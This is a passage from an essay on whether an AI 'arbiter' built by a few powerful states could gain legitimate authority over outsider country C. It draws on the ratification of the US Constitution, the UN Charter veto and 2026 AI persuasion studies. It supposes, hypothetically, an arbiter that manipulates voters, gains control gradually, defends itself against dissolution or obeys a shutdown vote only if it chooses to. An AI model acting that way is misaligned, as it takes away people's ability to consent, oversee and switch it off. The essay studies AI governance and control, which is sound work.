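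### Nine states out of thirteen

In February 1787 the American Congress called a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The Articles joined thirteen states and could be changed only if Congress and every state legislature agreed. Rhode Island refused to send anyone. The other twelve states sent 55 delegates, who met in secret, abandoned the Articles and wrote a new constitution.

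The delegates also replaced the rule for approving the Constitution. It would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine states had ratified it, and it would bind only the states that ratified it. Under the old rule, Rhode Island alone could have blocked it. In *Federalist* No. 40, Madison admitted that the convention had departed from its instructions here, but he argued that it had only made a proposal, which had no force until the people approved it.

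Several states nearly rejected the Constitution. Massachusetts ratified it by 187 votes to 168, after its supporters agreed to recommend amendments. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, followed by Virginia, by 89 to 79, and New York, by 30 to 27. North Carolina's convention declined to ratify without a bill of rights, and the state stayed out until November 1789, months after the new government had begun work. Critics there and elsewhere helped to bring about the first ten amendments, which took effect in 1791. For the men who could vote in these states, this seems a good repair of the Philadelphia convention's breach of its mandate, because they could read the text, argue about it, refuse it and get it changed.

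Rhode Island had less choice. In March 1788 its voters rejected the Constitution by about 2,700 to 240, although most supporters boycotted the vote. In May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and Providence threatened to secede from the state. Rhode Island's convention then ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32. C would be in much the same position if it signed an arbiter treaty under sanctions.

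Most Americans had no vote on the Constitution. The historian Charles Beard guessed in 1913 that about 160,000 people, no more than 5 percent of the population, had expressed an opinion on it at the polls. Nearly all women were excluded, as were Native nations whose land the new government would claim. The 1790 census counted about 700,000 enslaved people, or 18 percent of the population. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them when it shared out seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states more power, and it required free states to return anyone who escaped.

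The state conventions that ratified the Constitution could not approve its protections for slavery on behalf of the people they harmed. Slavery ended in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Many descendants of enslaved Americans have since claimed the Constitution as their own and used it to win their rights. Their acceptance strengthens the Constitution's authority over the living, but cannot make it legitimate towards people who died enslaved under it.

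### San Francisco, 1945

The founders of the United Nations also wrote a text and asked others to approve it. According to Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the United States and Britain did most of the work before the founding conference met. They then sponsored the conference together with the Soviet Union and China. It opened in San Francisco in April 1945 and brought together fifty delegations. The sponsors' draft gave each permanent member of the Security Council a veto.

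Smaller states objected that a veto for a few contradicted the equality of all states that the sponsors had proclaimed during the war. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts that the Australian delegate Herbert Evatt objected to a veto over attempts to settle disputes by talking, but did not mind one over the use of force, since the great powers would have to do the fighting.

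Even the scope of the veto was unclear. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, reports that New Zealand asked the sponsors to explain exactly which decisions the veto affected, and that only Britain agreed to do so. On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsors 23 written questions. These exposed a split among the sponsors, because the Soviet Union wanted a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a dispute. Stalin dropped this demand on 6 June, after an American envoy raised it with him in Moscow. The smaller states had improved the Charter by asking what it meant, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled the answer between themselves.

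The sponsors refused to compromise on the rest. In their statement of 7 June, reprinted in the Yearbook of the United Nations, they called the voting formula "essential if an international organization is to be created". Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told the other delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them.

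Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 delegations abstaining and 5 absent. He noted in a further cable, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), that some of the abstainers had declared support for his general position. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 delegations abstaining.

Committees at San Francisco decided by a two-thirds majority, so the veto would have failed, with 30 of 47 votes (64 percent), if the fifteen abstainers had voted no. The smaller states therefore had enough votes to block it but believed that doing so would leave them with no United Nations. In a 1955 debate, Iraq's delegate recalled that most of them had opposed the veto and had accepted it only for that reason (United Nations, 1955). Several Latin American governments, however, resented the accusation that they had abstained under pressure.

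The sponsors' warning was partly true. James thinks there would have been no United Nations without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. But he calls three "the irreducible number", and the Charter gives vetoes to five states. Britain pressed for France to have one, and the United States pressed for China to have one. The sponsors presented all five as a single condition, so the smaller states could not accept the three necessary vetoes and reject the other two. An arbiter's builders could do the same by calling every clause of their treaty essential when only some are.

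### The review conference that never met

Several delegations said they would accept the voting formula more readily if a later conference could revise it without a veto. The result was a special provision in Article 109, which Finkelstein (2009), in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, traces to the fear that the five great powers would dominate the organisation if they worked together. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's then eleven members could call a conference to review the Charter. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question would go on that session's agenda automatically, and the Assembly would need only a simple majority to call one.

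But the conference could only recommend changes. They would take effect only if two-thirds of the members ratified them, including all five permanent members, so each of the five could block the removal of its own veto. Denmark's delegate pointed this out in the 1955 debate and concluded that nobody could abolish the veto.

The Assembly nevertheless voted that November to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed in December. Sharei, in *Reviving Article 109*, notes that the Soviet Union voted against this and France abstained, but neither could block it. The Assembly set up a committee, open to every member, to choose a date. It was still meeting in September 1967, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967). That year the Assembly kept the committee but stopped asking when it would report, and no review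 conference has ever met.

Sharei, who wants to revive Article 109, argues that the permanent members can give way under pressure. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour, while France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United States and Britain abstained. All five had ratified the change by August 1965, because UN membership had more than doubled and none of them wanted to be the only one blocking it. The enlargement was a gain for the outsiders, although it left every veto in place.

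The smaller states also got a way to leave. The conference declared that the United Nations would not force a member to stay if an amendment it could not accept changed its obligations, or if the organisation failed to keep the peace. C would get less from MIRI's draft, which lets the members attack a state even after it has withdrawn.

Of the UN's 193 members, 142 joined after its founding and had no part in the original bargain. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies. The later members chose to join, which gives the arrangement some legitimacy, but they could not remove the vetoes in the Security Council. Iraq's delegate made this point in 1955, when the organisation had only sixty members.

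### What makes a later yes count

Approval can authorise an institution only if people could have withheld it. If C would have approved any arbiter, its approval does not support this one. C's approval therefore has to meet four conditions.

C needs a tolerable alternative to saying yes. Rhode Island lacked one in 1790, and the smaller states thought they lacked one in 1945. A real danger may make every option bad, so the alternative need not be pleasant, but the builders should not make it worse to win the vote.

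Later approval must also be adequately informed. Someone who approves a published treaty has not approved its secret terms, such as those of Consensus-1. Approval has a similar weakness if it is given before anyone has explained how a veto works, as New Zealand feared in 1945.

For later approval to count, a refusal must have an effect. In April 1938, a month after German troops occupied Austria, 99.7 percent of voters approved union with Germany, according to the official count. Even a fair count would have done very little to authorise the union, because the troops would have stayed however people voted.

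Finally, the people who approve need some power to change the terms, because a vote on a finished text accepts or rejects all of them together. Suppose C values the safety an arbiter provides at 40 and the harm from the builders' privileges at 15. C will approve the text for a net gain of 25, but that does not show that it accepts the privileges. Massachusetts could vote yes and still press for amendments. Without a similar power, C cannot separate the terms it accepts from those it merely tolerates.

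Even approval that meets all four conditions can repair only the wrongs done to the people who give it. In law, if your neighbour sells your car without permission, you can approve the sale afterwards, provided that you know the facts, but nobody else can approve it for you. Similarly, C's people could forgive the arbiter for shutting down their own data centre, but not for a shutdown in another country. Nor could they speak for anyone who had died because of a shutdown.

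### Country C votes on three dates

The builders could ask C to approve the arbiter before deployment, two years afterward while people can still switch it off, or once outsiders can no longer resist it.

| Condition | Before deployment | While people can switch it off | After resistance is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable alternative | Possibly, if inspectors can hold the line | Only if a fallback is ready | No |
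| Adequate information | Design known, performance unknown | Best, with a record to audit | Perhaps, if outsiders can still audit it |
| Refusal with effect | Yes, if the builders wait for the result | Yes, if a no removes its power | Only if the arbiter chooses to obey |
| Power to change terms | Greatest | Some | Only what its rules allow |

C has the most leverage before deployment, when it could join other outsiders in demanding an independent court or a higher cap. But at that point the arbiter would not yet have judged a real case, so C would have to rely on tests that the builders designed.

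Two years later C can examine what the arbiter has done, with the help of outside auditors. But by then countries may have dismissed their inspectors and let other safeguards decay, so switching the arbiter off might restart the race. C's refusal would also have no effect unless outsiders had some control over the switch, because otherwise C could only ask Washington and Beijing to turn the arbiter off.

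By the last date, a vote of 95 percent in favour would authorise very little, because the arbiter would rule C whatever the result. The vote might still show that people were content. The builders could reply that they had designed the arbiter to shut down if it lost. C's refusal would then have an effect, but only if the arbiter actually shut down as they had promised. The most convincing evidence that it would do so would be that it had already lost a vote and shut down.

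Waiting therefore gives C better information but less power to act on it. The middle date looks best, but only if the builders keep the arbiter easy to remove until then, and they will be tempted not to.

### Whether an AI could win its own referendum

In a vote on an AI arbiter, unlike the vote in Massachusetts, the arbiter or other AI systems that its builders control might persuade voters to approve it. Researchers tested how well AI persuades in 2026, with mixed results.

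*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

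The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found.

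In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Velez et al. conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an argument.

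Suppose 52 percent of C's voters oppose the arbiter and 48 percent support it. A stealth campaign that moved 1 percent of voters would not change the result, though it would have reversed Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, which failed with 49.4 percent in favour. Open persuasion could do more. If one conversation turned 21 of every 100 opponents into supporters, the builders could win C's vote by reaching only a fifth of the opponents. They might reach that many if most people in C asked the builders' chatbots how the arbiter works. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI has had such effects outside experiments.

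Persuasion alone does not undermine a vote. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that explained the arbiter accurately would make C's approval more informed. But if voters cannot tell its true claims from its false ones, they cannot be sure whether it is persuading or manipulating them. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that persuasive AI may give power to whoever decides which positions it will argue for, and here that could be the builders.

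Better rules for the referendum would help. The builders could give the arbiter's critics equally capable AI systems and let independent experts check both sides' claims. They could also limit campaign chatbots to human length and speed, which removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. C could hold two votes a year apart and approve the arbiter only if it won both. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect it measured remained after one month, so a few weeks between votes would be too short.

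These safeguards are based on the assumption that persuasion comes in short bursts. Nobody has tested what happens when the same systems advise a country's ministers, write its news and answer its voters' questions for years. An arbiter might also be far more persuasive than the models in these experiments, which is another reason to hold the vote before it becomes powerful.

### A founding in stages

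The builders could deal with much of this by founding the arbiter in stages. At first it would have a narrow interim mandate, such as pausing training runs that look catastrophic, and could not impose lasting penalties. This resembles the provisional authority that Kant allowed people who are preparing for a common government. The builders would apply the same restraints to their own projects.

Outside observers would attend from the first day of the talks. They would see the drafts, the test results and the options the negotiators rejected, so C would not have to take the builders' word that a fairer arbiter was impossible. Observers would not have a vote, so their presence would not replace a share in the design, but the builders would struggle to argue that a few observers made the project too slow.

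After perhaps two years, outsiders would vote on a permanent mandate. The treaty should require their votes to be counted separately from the builders'. If everyone voted together and all 1.75 billion people in the United States and China were in favour, the arbiter could win a worldwide majority with the support of only 37 percent of outsiders. A separate count would require most outsiders to agree. They should also be able to propose amendments before the vote, rather than only accept or reject the whole text.

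The builders would transfer hard power only after ratification. This is hard to ensure because an arbiter can gain control gradually, as Consensus-1 did with each delivery of chips. A treaty could limit the interim arbiter to 10 percent of the world's AI chips and let outside inspectors count them.

Under a staged founding, the mandate would expire if the outsiders voted no or the vote never took place, so the builders would lose their arbiter if they stalled. Under Article 109, by contrast, the veto continued while a committee looked for a date. There is a United Nations precedent for a body with a built-in end. The June 1945 agreement that set up the Preparatory Commission provided that it would cease to exist when the organisation elected its first secretary-general. But the Commission arranged meetings and prepared agendas, and an arbiter that could defend itself would be much harder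 to dissolve.

The expiry must be certain, but its consequences must also be tolerable. If a no vote immediately brought back an unrestrained race, C would hardly dare to vote no. The treaty could let the arbiter keep its power to pause dangerous runs for one non-renewable year while the parties renegotiated and human inspectors prepared to take over. A majority rule would also prevent any single state from demanding concessions in return for a yes vote.

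The rivals might dislike this plan more than C would. An arbiter that may be gone in two years gives A less protection against a stronger B. Sunset clauses have the same weakness. The kill switches in Plan A could make up for some of the lost protection, but a rival that feared an attack within those two years might still refuse to wait for a vote.

### If there is no time

The builders' best objection is that there may not be time for a referendum. If an uncontrolled AI could escape within weeks, it would be reckless to leave it alone while 190 governments held votes, and people in the excluded countries might die along with everyone else.

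But ratification can be quicker than this suggests. The US Constitution got the nine state ratifications it needed in nine months, even though news travelled slowly. The UN Charter took effect with 29 ratifications, less than four months after delegates signed it. The designers of Consensus-1 expected to need nearly a year just to make its chips, so governments could have voted during that time. A vote that early would have to rely on tests of the design, so outsiders should get another vote once there was a record to judge.

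A shorter deadline would justify acting before getting approval, but only against the immediate danger. Firefighters may break down your door without asking if a fire is spreading, but they may not keep the house. The builders could pause C's training run tonight and still admit observers tomorrow, keep the mandate temporary and hold the vote next year. They should also have to explain why they ran out of time, since they may have spent years racing each other when they could have been consulting C.

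The hardest case arises if only an arbiter with full and irreversible power could prevent the catastrophe. One rival would be tempted to seize any off switch, and any vote would come too late. Building the arbiter might then still be the right choice, in the sense Simmons calls justification. But a later vote could not give it the right to rule C, because the arbiter would keep its power even if C refused.
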